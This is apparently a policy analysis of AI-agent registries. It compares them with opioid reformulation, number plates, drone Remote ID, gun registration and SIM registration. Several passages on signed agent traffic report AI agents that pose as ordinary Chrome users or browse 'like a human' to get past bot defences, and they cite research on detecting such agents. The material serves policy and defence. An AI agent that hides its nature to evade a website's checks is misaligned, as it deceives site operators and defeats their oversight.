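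Researchers disagree about how much of this the new pill caused. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied West Virginia, where most opioid pills were not OxyContin. The shift from prescription to illegal opioids in the state's overdose deaths matched the fall in total shipments, which began in 2011, more closely than the change to OxyContin. But falling shipments also restrict supply, so this evidence does little to undermine the idea that people turned to illegal drugs when legal ones became harder to get.

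The shift from OxyContin to heroin is probably close to a worst case for a registry. Many OxyContin users were addicted, and heroin was cheap and widely available. Most principals don't need an agent as badly as those users needed the drug. The comparison is strongest for professional criminals who can easily get an agent with fewer safeguards.

### Measurement traps

US death records cover heroin as well as prescription pills, so the OxyContin researchers could still count deaths when people switched drugs. Evaluators of a registry would lack that advantage. If an unregistered agent passes for a human customer and buys a camera with a stolen card, the bank will probably record the purchase as ordinary card fraud.

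Evaluators can get around this by measuring all card fraud, whether or not anyone suspects an agent. Drug researchers can similarly count all drug poisoning deaths. Evans and colleagues note that 20–25% of these deaths have no specific drug on record, which makes the figures for heroin less reliable but doesn't affect the total. But a broad total can hide a real effect. If agents cause 2% of card fraud, a rule that cuts agent-caused fraud by 30% reduces the total by only 0.6%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

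A total for one kind of harm can also miss a rise in another. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, found evidence that vehicle theft rose after OxyContin was reformulated, possibly because some users stole to pay for drugs. They tested many outcomes, so this result could be a coincidence, but a count of overdoses would not have included these thefts. Similarly, a fraudster shut out of shops might turn to blackmail, which card-fraud figures don't include.

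Registration also changes how much harm investigators detect, so recorded harm can rise while actual harm falls, or the reverse. Suppose that agents commit 100 frauds a year and investigators trace and record 20 of them. If a registry reduces the frauds to 70 but helps investigators trace 40% of them, the recorded number rises to 28. If the frauds instead increase to 120 and move to channels where investigators can trace only 10%, the recorded number falls to 12.

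Powell and Pacula faced a version of this problem, because better recording of fentanyl could have made fentanyl deaths appear to rise. If officials had only been relabelling deaths, the number with no specific drug on record should have fallen in the same states, but it did not. Evaluators of a registry could similarly check whether frauds of unknown origin fall as frauds traced to agents rise.

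Registration counts are weak evidence about harm, even if every registered identity is genuine, because participation can rise or fall without harm doing the same. Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing opioids or heroin probably fell after 2010, yet combined deaths from these drugs did not. The number of registered agents will also grow simply because agents are becoming more common, whatever happens to harm.

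That growth makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable, since harm from agents may rise even if a rule is working. The usual solution is to compare services the rule covers with services it doesn't, but displacement can distort this comparison too. Suppose a rule covers only large platforms. Fraud there falls from 100 cases to 80, and the other 20 move to smaller platforms, where fraud rises from 100 to 120. An evaluator who uses the smaller platforms as the comparison would conclude that the rule prevented 40 frauds, when it prevented none.

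Criminologists try to avoid this by measuring crime separately in the area where it is most likely to move and in a comparison area that should be unaffected. For AI agents, it may be hard to find a comparison service that displaced fraud cannot reach.

Evaluators also need to keep measuring for long enough. In the OxyContin case, the large rise in total overdose deaths became clear only with several more years of data.

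## Checking whether registration can be seen in use: vehicles and drones

A default-deny rule affects an unregistered agent only if somebody notices that the registration is missing. Visibility also matters for displacement, because more principals will stay outside a registry if nobody can tell the difference. Almost anyone can spot a car without a licence plate, while checking a drone takes a radio receiver and access to a government database. Hadfield and colleagues compare their proposed identifier for agents to a licence plate, but agents are harder to check than either cars or drones because a shop may not know that its customer is an agent at all.

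### Why unregistered cars are easy to find

A number plate is useful largely because other checks depend on it. An officer can use the plate to look up the car's register entry, which includes the vehicle identification number that the manufacturer stamps into the body. Someone who swaps the plates would also have to alter that number to get past a careful officer. In Britain, most cars over three years old need a current safety inspection before their owners can tax them, and the inspector looks at both the plate and the identification number. Insurers record which cars they cover. A driver who neglects one duty therefore tends to have trouble with another, and a camera that reads the plate can check several duties at once.

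Irish police now check plates against an insurance database using cameras or their phones. They seized 38,546 uninsured vehicles in the first 24 months, according to The Irish Times' *Nearly 20,000 uninsured vehicles seized by gardaí in 2025, new figures show* (2026). The checks do catch people, but the number of seizures doesn't measure whether fewer people drive uninsured.

Cars are also hard to hide. A car is a single physical object, it is of little use away from public roads, and the authorities can seize it. GB News' *Car tax issues prompt 28,000 drivers to illegally remove wheel clamps* reports that Britain's licensing agency, the DVLA, clamped more than 150,000 untaxed vehicles in 2025, although, as the title indicates, some drivers remove the clamps.

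The Department for Transport estimated in *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) that 1.3% of vehicles in British traffic were untaxed, based on number plates that observers recorded at 269 roadside sites. This is still the latest figure because the next survey has been postponed, according to the department's *Vehicles statistics* page.

Nearly every US state requires drivers to have insurance, but 15.4% had none in 2023, with rates ranging from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025). The council presumes that rising prices are part of the reason. Most of these cars presumably have plates, but a passer-by can't tell from a plate whether the insurance has lapsed. Despite its cameras, Britain has an estimated 300,000 uninsured cars on the road each day, according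 to CILT UK's *Record number of uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026).

Britain's abolition of the vehicle tax disc gives a rough idea of how much visibility matters. Until October 2014, drivers had to display a paper disc on the windscreen showing when their tax ran out. The untaxed share of traffic rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2015, and the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* for 2015 attribute the increase largely to the October 2014 licensing changes. By 2021 the share had reached 1.9%, according to City AM's *Number of UK unlicensed vehicles up by 85,000, DfT stats show*, which links the rise to the end of the disc.

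The disc probably wasn't the only reason for the earlier figure. In the same month, tax stopped passing to the new owner when a car changed hands, so some buyers must have driven untaxed cars by mistake. Even when evasion peaked, about 98% of vehicles in traffic were taxed. Cameras and databases seem to have replaced most of what a passer-by could once see on the windscreen, but they need a number plate that is readable and genuine.

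### False and unreadable plates

When cameras check registration, drivers can avoid the check by using ghost plates, which look normal to a person but are hard for cameras to read. In December 2025 a British parliamentary group reported that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may have modified plates that break the rules, including ghost plates, according to Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates*. That upper estimate would be about 6.7% of vehicles, roughly five times the untaxed share, and some of these drivers probably just wanted decorative lettering.

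Transport for London found illegal plates on 41% of 1,000 vehicles in one set of checks. Motor Finance Online reports this figure in connection with taxi drivers who tamper with plates to avoid road charges, so the sample is unlikely to represent ordinary traffic.

Cloned plates are harder to detect than ghost plates. The driver copies the number of another car, preferably one of the same model and colour, so a camera check returns a valid record. The other car's owner then receives the fines and sometimes a visit from the police. Clones could also distort the tax survey, which would presumably count a cloned car as taxed if the car it copied was taxed.

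Getting a false plate made is not difficult. Britain has 34,455 registered plate suppliers, many working from private homes or small workshops, and nobody checks their backgrounds, according to RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. In a written answer to UK Parliament (2026), the government said the DVLA was working with police chiefs on better enforcement.

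In Texas, the weak point was the state's system for issuing temporary paper tags. Licence holders could enter false details and generate authentic tags, as Lamb County Leader-News' *New Texas license plate law takes effect* explains. In 2021 the FBI found that three people had sold more than half a million fraudulent tags to buyers across the country, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *License Plate News*. Some drivers used fake tags to avoid registering their cars or paying tolls. CBS News' *Texas law to replace temporary paper license plates with metal ones* reports that the push for a new law began after Brandon Tsai, a police officer, died in 2022 while chasing a car with fraudulent plates.

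Texas first redesigned its paper tags with new security features. In its analysis of the bill that followed, the Texas Legislature noted doubts about whether these would work and cited news reports of a black market worth more than $200 million. Security features make tags harder to forge, but a dealer who enters false details still gets a tag with those features. On 1 July 2025, Texas stopped issuing most paper tags and switched to metal plates, which a dishonest dealer can't print for every buyer. The state had taken extra time to build a system for distributing and tracking the plates.

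Digital signatures are much harder to copy than plates, so cloning should be a smaller problem for agents as long as nobody steals the signing key. Signatures would not prevent the Texas problem, though, because if a registry accepts false details, an agent can have a valid signature linked to a useless record.

### Drones: from registration to Remote ID

In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to require owners of small drones to register and to mark each drone with their registration number. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists because a 2012 law had barred the agency from making new rules about model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement in December 2017 through a defence act. The court ruled on the agency's powers and did not assess whether registration worked.

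Police could use the registration number only if the drone crashed or they caught it on the ground. Remote ID, which the FAA calls a digital licence plate, is meant to make registration visible in flight. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifier, the time, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot's controls. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the controls' location. The broadcast does not include the owner's name, which authorised officials have to look up.

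Remote ID is better than a number plate in one respect, because it can lead an officer straight to the pilot. But many drones still don't have it. The original deadline for pilots was September 2023, and the FAA gave those who could not comply until March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that in April 2025 only 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones included Remote ID equipment. These are shares of registrations, not flights, so they may count drones that rarely fly, and they leave out drones whose owners never registered.

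Confusion explains some of the gap. In December 2025 the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht of Rupprecht Law checked the aircraft registry for drones from four manufacturers, including makers of crop sprayers, and found that 62% of 7,459 registrations appeared not to comply. Many owners seem to have assumed that the manufacturer had taken care of everything, and registered the airframe's serial number instead of the Remote ID serial number. Only 18 had registered an add-on module. The count covers a small, unusual part of the market and depends on matching serial number formats, but it suggests that a rule will work better if the manufacturer has to comply before the product reaches the customer. For agents, that would mean putting the duty on the provider wherever there is one.

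The broadcasts are also hard to receive. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, placed sensors near several US airports, which picked up drones only within about ten miles. No national network combines such sensors. Most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, which leaves police little time to respond. The airport sensors also could not measure evasion, because they cannot detect a drone that broadcasts nothing.

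Many police officers did not know how to use Remote ID, the digital licence plate for drones. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the local, state and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about it. The FAA then had no timetable for giving police direct access to registration data. It has since built an interface for looking up registrations, and demonstrated an application to police at a conference in March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security was planning an app for August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on this as open. GAO says finding the pilot is one of the biggest challenges in drone incidents, and for several years most police could not use Remote ID to do it.

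People can also avoid the system legally. Recreational drones that weigh 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less need neither registration nor Remote ID, and DJI, the dominant manufacturer, sells models that weigh 249 grams. This displacement is probably fairly harmless, because a lighter drone does less damage when it hits something. In the formula for total harm, m is therefore likely to be below 1.

Home-built drones are more worrying. Hobbyists may build a drone without Remote ID, but if it is above the weight limit, they must add a module or fly it at an approved site. As with home-made firearms, the parts work just as well if the builder ignores the rule.

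It is unclear how much this matters for crime. Smugglers use drones to drop drugs and phones into prisons, but there seems to be no public count of how many of those drones were home-built or had Remote ID switched off. In one well-known case from July 2020, before Remote ID was required, somebody flew a modified DJI drone trailing copper wire near an electrical substation in Pennsylvania, apparently to cause a short circuit. US security agencies later noted that the operator had removed the camera, the memory card and all identifying marks. An operator who took those steps would probably have disabled Remote ID too.

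A police officer who sees a drone overhead but receives no identification signal from it can go and look for the pilot. The drone may be exempt or faulty, or the pilot may be hiding. A shop usually has no comparable way to see an AI agent.

### Signed agent traffic

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by the name that each one sends with its requests, which any program can fake. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, replaces the name with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

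1. The agent's provider creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key listed at that address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. The draft also doesn't stop a provider from abandoning one address and setting up another. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents.

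By default, a signature may cover little more than which website the request is for. It doesn't have to cover the contents of an order, so someone who intercepted it could reuse it at the same shop until it expired. Agents can prevent this by signing more of each request, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

Web Bot Auth is therefore like a number plate that drivers make themselves but nobody else can copy. A registry would still have to link the address to a principal. The key also belongs to the provider, so a signature from ChatGPT's agent identifies OpenAI, not the person using the agent.

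At the start of 2026, only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six used browser names and home or local internet addresses that made them look like ordinary Chrome users, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Browser Use's maker advertises that the agent gets past bot defences and browses "like a human".

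Adoption has grown since then. CHEQ reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests from its own bots in June. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* says that Amazon's service for running agents signs requests by default, but it still calls the method niche on the open web. Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature.

Websites also give agents a reason not to identify themselves, whereas drivers get into trouble for removing a number plate. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent otherwise identical requests to the 10,000 most popular sites, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. The sites refused the declared agent 21% of the time and gave it a different page 5% of the time. When the program called itself Firefox instead, only 0.5% refused.

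Chen and colleagues also sent requests through Anthropic's real page fetcher, which sites can recognise by its internet address. It retrieved 77% of the pages that had been blocked when they used an imitation of it. This test used addresses instead of signatures and covered only 326 pages, but it suggests that honest providers would gain from proving who they are. How much they gain depends on website owners, because Akamai, which carries traffic for many websites, checks signatures but lets each site's owner decide whether to admit the agent.

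### Detecting agents that don't sign

A website can also look for agents that hide. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites with common defences, such as puzzles meant to stop bots. Some agents got past every defence. But when the researchers combined details of the network connection, the request and the browser, they could tell all six from human visitors. Disguising an agent often made it easier to spot, because the disguise was unusual.

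Websites can also recognise agents by their behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted whole blocks of text, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. They scrolled in jumps, and some placed the cursor on a button without moving it across the page. A classifier trained on these patterns made almost no mistakes, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

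That accuracy would probably fall outside the laboratory. The classifier was tested on the same seven agents, tasks and site it was trained on, and developers had little reason to make the agents imitate human typing. Once shops refuse agents that type too fast, developers can slow them down. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people.

### What a missing signature proves

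Most unsigned requests come from people. Humans made about 64.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). An unsigned request may also come from an honest agent whose provider has not adopted signatures, or from one that works inside its user's browser.

Even when a shop knows that a visitor is an agent, what it can conclude from a missing signature depends on how many honest agents sign. Suppose that a shop gets 2,000 visits from agents, each a different one, and that 40 of these work for fraudsters who never sign:

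| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned honest agents | Unsigned fraudulent agents | Fraudulent share of unsigned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,764 | 40 | 2% |
| 90% | 196 | 40 | 17% |
| 99% | 20 | 40 | 67% |

At 10% signing, refusing unsigned agents would mostly punish honest ones. At 99%, an unsigned agent is much more suspicious and refusing it looks reasonable, but the higher rate doesn't make the 60 unsigned agents any easier to find among the shop's human customers. If there are 98,000 of those customers, and the shop's detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, it will flag 57 unsigned agents and 980 people, so about 19 of every 20 visitors the shop stops will be human.

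A signature doesn't prove good intentions either, since a fraudster can sign with a new key or use a respectable provider's agent. The safest approach for a shop may be to rely less on knowing whether a customer is an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to check signatures where they exist, but to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person is clicking. Before any important action, it recommends that the organisation apply spending limits, ask the customer to confirm, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. The camera shop could do all of this for every customer, human or agent, though buying a camera would take everyone a little more effort.

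## Checking what can replace the registered thing: firearms

When shops refuse a fraudster's unregistered agent, the fraudster may look for something that does the same job without a registration. In the formula for total harm, a substitute that is cheap and easy to get raises d, the share of uses that move, and one that works well raises m, the harm each use does after moving. Firearms are a useful test of this step because governments have registered them for decades, and people who want a gun that can't be traced to them can steal one, have somebody else buy it or, more recently, make one at home.

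### Registering the gun and licensing the buyer

Registration records who owns a particular gun, while licensing determines who may have one. Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* that several US states have permit-to-purchase laws, which require a buyer to get a licence from a law enforcement agency before buying a handgun. Applicants often have to appear in person and give fingerprints.

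The United States has no general federal gun register, but the police can still trace many guns. Parsons (2026) describes the system in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on a site run by the gun control group Everytown. Dealers keep records of their own sales and hand them over to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) only when they go out of business. The ATF can search those records by serial number but not by name, because federal law forbids a register of gun owners. To trace a gun, the ATF works from the serial number to the manufacturer, then to the dealer and the first buyer.

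By 2025, more than 80% of traces found a source, according to *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026). But historically, more than 60% of the guns the ATF successfully traced had left the shop over three years earlier. Many had presumably changed hands since then, and the first buyers may not know where the guns went.

Federal law does require registration for a few kinds of weapon, or did until recently. Registration had been compulsory for silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns since 1934, but in October 2026 the ATF announced that it would make it voluntary (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, on the same Everytown site). A judge had ruled that the government could not enforce parts of the law against the people who had sued, and the agency extended the ruling to everyone.

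### What reviews of the evidence say

*The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) is the first edition of the most thorough review of American gun laws, and four more editions have followed. The reviewers grade the evidence for each effect of each law as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, with supportive the strongest.

RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reports that the second edition of its review found only inconclusive evidence on laws that require gun sales to be recorded or guns to be registered. The review found slightly stronger evidence, rated "limited", that licensing reduces suicide among adults. The 2024 edition added limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. The final edition draws on 207 studies,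 and RAND (2026) says it gives more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicide, though We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that the evidence is still only "limited". RAND's announcement of the final edition reports no new finding on registration.

The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2020), took the review's second edition to show that no solid body of evidence supports licensing or registration. That was a fair description of the research, but Rosanna Smart, who oversees the review, told The Trace that weak evidence does not mean a law is ineffective or not worth trying.

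Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, explain why the effects of gun laws are hard to detect. There are only 50 states to compare, homicides are rare in statistical terms, and states often pass several gun laws at about the same time. If a state has 200 homicides a year and a new law prevents 5% of them, ten fewer people die, but the yearly count typically varies by about 14 through chance alone. Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but other conditions can change in that time. Murphy and Morral add that these limits can also lead researchers to overstate the effects they do find, so large estimates deserve as much suspicion as null results.

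Substitution has received even less attention. A now-inactive Community Guide review of registration and licensing lists substitution among the questions that still need research. Studies of gun laws in general offer a few hints. Murphy and Morral cite a study by Ghiani, Hawkins and Baum in which states that added gun laws had fewer firearm suicides but more suicides by other methods among several groups, which looks like displacement. They also cite Morrison and colleagues, who found that firearm homicide fell in neighbouring states too, which looks like a diffusion of benefits. Both studies only counted laws, so neither can isolate the effect of registration.

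### Permits in Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut began requiring permits for handgun buyers in 1995, and Missouri repealed a similar requirement in 2007. Researchers have studied both changes with the synthetic control method. For Connecticut, they take a weighted average of other states' homicide rates, choosing the weights so that the average follows Connecticut's rate before 1995 as closely as possible. The gap between the two rates after 1995 is the estimated effect of the law.

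Kara Rudolph and colleagues used this method in 2015 with data up to 2005 and linked the permit law to a 40% fall in firearm homicide. A review of such studies, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, notes that a simpler before-and-after comparison with other states showed a smaller fall.

The economist John Lott accused the researchers of cherry-picking by ending the study period in 2005. When Alexander McCourt and colleagues extended it to 2017, the estimate dropped to about 28%. The imaginary Connecticut was also built mostly from Rhode Island's data, so anything unusual there could distort the result. Researchers can check for this by leaving out each comparison state in turn, as Doucette and colleagues did in their study of gunshot injuries.

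The Missouri studies support the same conclusion. In 2014 Daniel Webster and colleagues estimated that the repeal had raised firearm homicide by about a quarter, and McCourt and colleagues later put the rise at almost half. Webster's group also found that police were recovering more guns soon after Missouri dealers sold them, as would be expected if straw purchases had become easier. But the bill that ended permits also widened the right to use deadly force against intruders. RAND found supportive evidence that "stand your ground" laws, which are related, are associated with more firearm homicides, so the permit repeal may not explain the whole increase.

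*Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* shows another problem with the method. From 2006, a year before the repeal, suicides without a gun among young adults were already higher in the real Missouri than in the imaginary one. A permit law should have little direct effect on those deaths, so something else was probably changing.

Much of this research comes from one centre at Johns Hopkins University that also advocates for gun violence prevention. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024), an independent comparison of 48 states, gives its findings some support. It linked permit requirements to 18.3% lower firearm homicide, but found no reduction in states that required background checks on all sales but not permits. States that require permits also differ from the rest in other ways, and no comparison can adjust for all of them.

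Permit laws probably reduce homicide somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Supporters of an agent registry can't use this result as evidence, because a permit law screens people before they get a gun. The equivalent for agents would be a licence for principals, with a real chance of refusal.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada provides a more direct test of registration. It had kept a national register of handguns since 1934. In 1995, six years after a gunman murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school, Parliament extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. Owners could register them from late 1998 and had to do so by the start of 2003. The same law required every gun owner to hold a licence.

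Cost damaged the registry's reputation more than anything else. The government had told Parliament that fees would cover all but about C$2 million of it. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the firearms programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2004–05. That figure includes the licensing of owners, though opponents often quote it as the cost of the registry alone. Running the long-gun part cost far less than setting up the programme, so abolishing that part later could save only a small share of the total.

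The register eventually held roughly 7 million long guns, but nobody knew how many it should have held. A government survey had estimated that there were just under 8 million guns of all kinds, but critics suspected that many owners would not admit to having any. Some provinces refused to prosecute people who failed to register, and from 2006 a federal amnesty protected many of them. The police consulted the firearms database thousands of times a day, but many of those searches were automatic, so the number is weak evidence of how often the register helped.

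Researchers disagree about whether Canada's 1995 firearms law saved lives. Étienne Blais and colleagues studied homicide in the provinces from 1974 to 2004 and linked the law to a fall in homicides. Caillin Langmann used data up to 2008 and found no significant effect from that law or earlier ones. Firearm homicide was already falling before the law passed, so the answer depends on how each model projects the earlier trend. Licensing and registration also arrived together, so even a clear fall would not show which had caused it.

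Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in April 2012 and ordered its records destroyed, but kept licences and the handgun registry. Quebec went to court to keep its share of the data, lost in 2015, and started its own registry in 2018. Firearm homicide in Canada rose after 2013, but much of the increase involved handguns, which still had to be registered. Canadian police trace many of the handguns used in crime to the United States, and a long-gun registry could do very little about those.

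### New Zealand's unfinished registry

New Zealand stopped registering most rifles and shotguns in 1983, partly because the records were inaccurate, and relied on licensing owners instead. It opened a new registry in June 2023, after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch. Three years later, 138,115 of 219,955 licence holders (63%) had joined and registered 683,435 guns, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026).

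The remaining 37% are not necessarily breaking the law. Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm* reports that licence holders have until August 2028 to register, unless an event such as buying a gun, renewing a licence or moving house triggers the duty sooner. Those who knowingly give false information face a fine of up to NZ$20,000 or two years in prison, according to the NZ Herald. The regulator, then called the Firearms Safety Authority, acknowledged that its online system was "a bit clunky" and that people can make typing mistakes.

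A new Arms Act took effect in New Zealand in September 2026. It kept the registry but gave it to a regulator separate from the police. The New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) presents this change as a way to regain gun owners' trust. The Act also stops the regulator from recording anything that regulations don't require (New Zealand Government, *Better firearm laws locked and loaded*, 2026).

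It is too early to say how the registry has affected crime. The police hope it will stop lawful owners from supplying gangs, since an owner who secretly sells a gun may later have to explain where it is. This could work even though gang members don't register their guns. But it works only if the gun was registered before the sale, and a dishonest owner has until 2028 to sell one that wasn't.

### Straw purchases and theft

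Most criminals who want a gun don't need to make one. In a 2016 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 43% of prisoners who had carried a gun during their offence said they had bought it on the street or the underground market, and 25% said they had got it from a friend or relative or as a gift. Only 7% said they had bought it in their own name from a licensed dealer, and 6% said they had stolen it themselves.

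Many of the guns on the street started with a straw purchase, in which someone who can pass the background check buys a gun for someone who can't. Straw purchasers featured in 46% of the trafficking investigations that the ATF reviewed in the late 1990s, and in roughly 40% of those from 2017 to 2021. Others were stolen, and Americans reported more than a million guns stolen in the same five years, about 96% of them from private owners. These figures overlap, because a street dealer's stock may include both stolen and straw-purchased guns.

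In both cases the substitute is a factory-made gun with a genuine serial number. It works as well as any other gun, but the record leads to the wrong person. A register of every transfer would make repeat straw purchasers easier to spot, since somebody who buys ten pistols and no longer has any will struggle to explain where they went. It would help less with a single purchase if the buyer later reports the gun stolen.

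### Guns without serial numbers

A privately made firearm is one that someone other than a licensed manufacturer has made from a kit, from an unfinished frame or with a 3D printer. People call those without a serial number ghost guns because the police cannot trace them. The kits sold well partly because federal law did not count an unfinished frame as a firearm, so a buyer could order one without a background check and finish it with ordinary tools.

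American police recovered 1,629 privately made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to *Privately made firearm in the US*. The ATF's count passed 19,000 by 2021 and reached about 25,800 in 2022, so annual growth slowed from about a third in 2022 to about 7% in 2023. Some of the earlier growth may reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns.

*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* quotes an ATF count of about 45,240 suspected privately made guns recovered between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 692, or about 1.5%, came from investigations of homicide or attempted homicide. De Biasi, Braga and colleagues (2024) say in *Ghost guns and crime* that very little is known about the crimes connected with the rest. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a ghost gun does more harm than the gun it replaced.

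In August 2022 a federal rule brought many gun kits under the same requirements as finished guns. Companies that sold them had to get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks. People could still make a gun for their own use without a serial number, unless their state forbade it. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. It held that federal gun law covers at least some kits and unfinished frames, and left harder cases for later.

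There seems to be no public national count of recoveries after 2023, so the full effect of the rule is unclear. New York City police seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August in 2024, 168 in the same period of 2025 and 199 in 2026 (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). The police credit enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and New York's own restrictions on shipments, but say that 3D-printed guns are still increasing. Some makers may have switched from kits to printers. Federal agents have also warned of growing numbers of ghost guns in metro Atlanta (95.5 WSB, 2026, *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta*).

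### Did registration cause the growth?

Critics of gun control could read the rise of ghost guns as displacement, with strict laws driving people to untraceable weapons. Some evidence from California supports this reading. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* notes that ghost guns have been especially common in states with strict laws, and estimates that they made up about 20% of the crime guns that California police recovered in 2021. The estimate relies on guns whose manufacturer the police recorded as unknown. Part of the rise may come from a 2019 state law requiring serial numbers on home-made guns, which gave police a new reason to seize guns without them.

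The timing of the spread of ghost guns fits cheap manufacture better than registration. California had strict gun laws long before ghost guns began to appear in its crime data around 2015, when kits were becoming easy to buy and use. Ghost gun numbers also grew in places without registration. Georgia requires neither gun registration nor a permit to buy a gun, yet law enforcement agents in Atlanta report the same trend.

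Cheap manufacture seems to have made the growth possible, though strict laws probably made the kits more attractive to some buyers and affected where they sold best. Even so, many buyers may have wanted to avoid the background check more than the record, because the check would have stopped them from getting a gun at all. A person with a felony conviction has that motive in every state.

Ghost guns were only about 6% of the guns that New York police had seized by August 2026, in a city with some of the strictest gun laws in the country. A registry can therefore have a well-known workaround that most offenders don't use, perhaps because a stolen or straw-purchased gun is less trouble.

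### Regulating the parts

Lawmakers responded to ghost guns by regulating what people make them from. The 2022 rule covers kits, California requires buyers to get unfinished frames through licensed dealers, and New Zealand's registry includes major gun parts. These rules work best on items that have few other uses and come from few companies, which describes pistol frames much better than 3D printers. Manhattan's district attorney has asked one printer manufacturer to install software that would block gun designs, as Kriegstein reports, but people could still print guns on older printers.

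People can also weaken such rules by buying before they take effect. RAND found limited evidence that sales and prices of assault weapons and high-capacity magazines rise before a ban on them takes effect. A rule announced a year in advance gives people a year to stock up, and they can keep what they bought.

An AI agent's parts include a model, computing power to run it, and the accounts it uses to pay for things or send messages. Banks and large cloud companies are few enough for a law to reach. Ordinary computers, like 3D printers, are harder to regulate. A model already downloaded is like gun parts bought before a ban, except that its owner can copy it for free, while each ghost gun takes materials and several hours to make.

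The slogan about outlaws and guns, which critics also apply to AI, is therefore true only to the extent that outlaws can get a good substitute cheaply. If unregistered agents are slow, expensive or bad at fraud, many fraudsters will give up or risk registering. If unregistered agents are as good as registered ones and cost almost nothing, the registry will mainly affect principals who had little reason to avoid it, and any further reduction in harm will have to come from controls on the parts used to build agents or on the places where agents spend money.

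## Checking whether the name on the record is the real user: SIM cards

A registry helps investigators only if the name in it belongs to whoever is using the registered thing. With guns, the name often belongs to a straw purchaser or a burglary victim. The closest precedent for AI agents is the SIM card. SIM cards are cheap, and operators issue them by the million. Some 160 governments require people to register prepaid ones, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy page from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

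These laws are default-deny rules, and operators can enforce them easily because every ordinary call goes through their networks. An unregistered card can't pass for something else the way an unregistered agent can pass for a human shopper. If SIM registration fails to reduce crime, the most likely reasons are that the names are wrong, nobody looks them up, or criminals no longer need a local card.

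### From the shop to the state database

Customers with a monthly contract give their names because the operator has to bill them. Prepaid customers pay in advance, so without a registration law the operator has little reason to ask who they are. Under such a law, the customer shows an identity document in the shop, the seller records the details and the operator activates the card.

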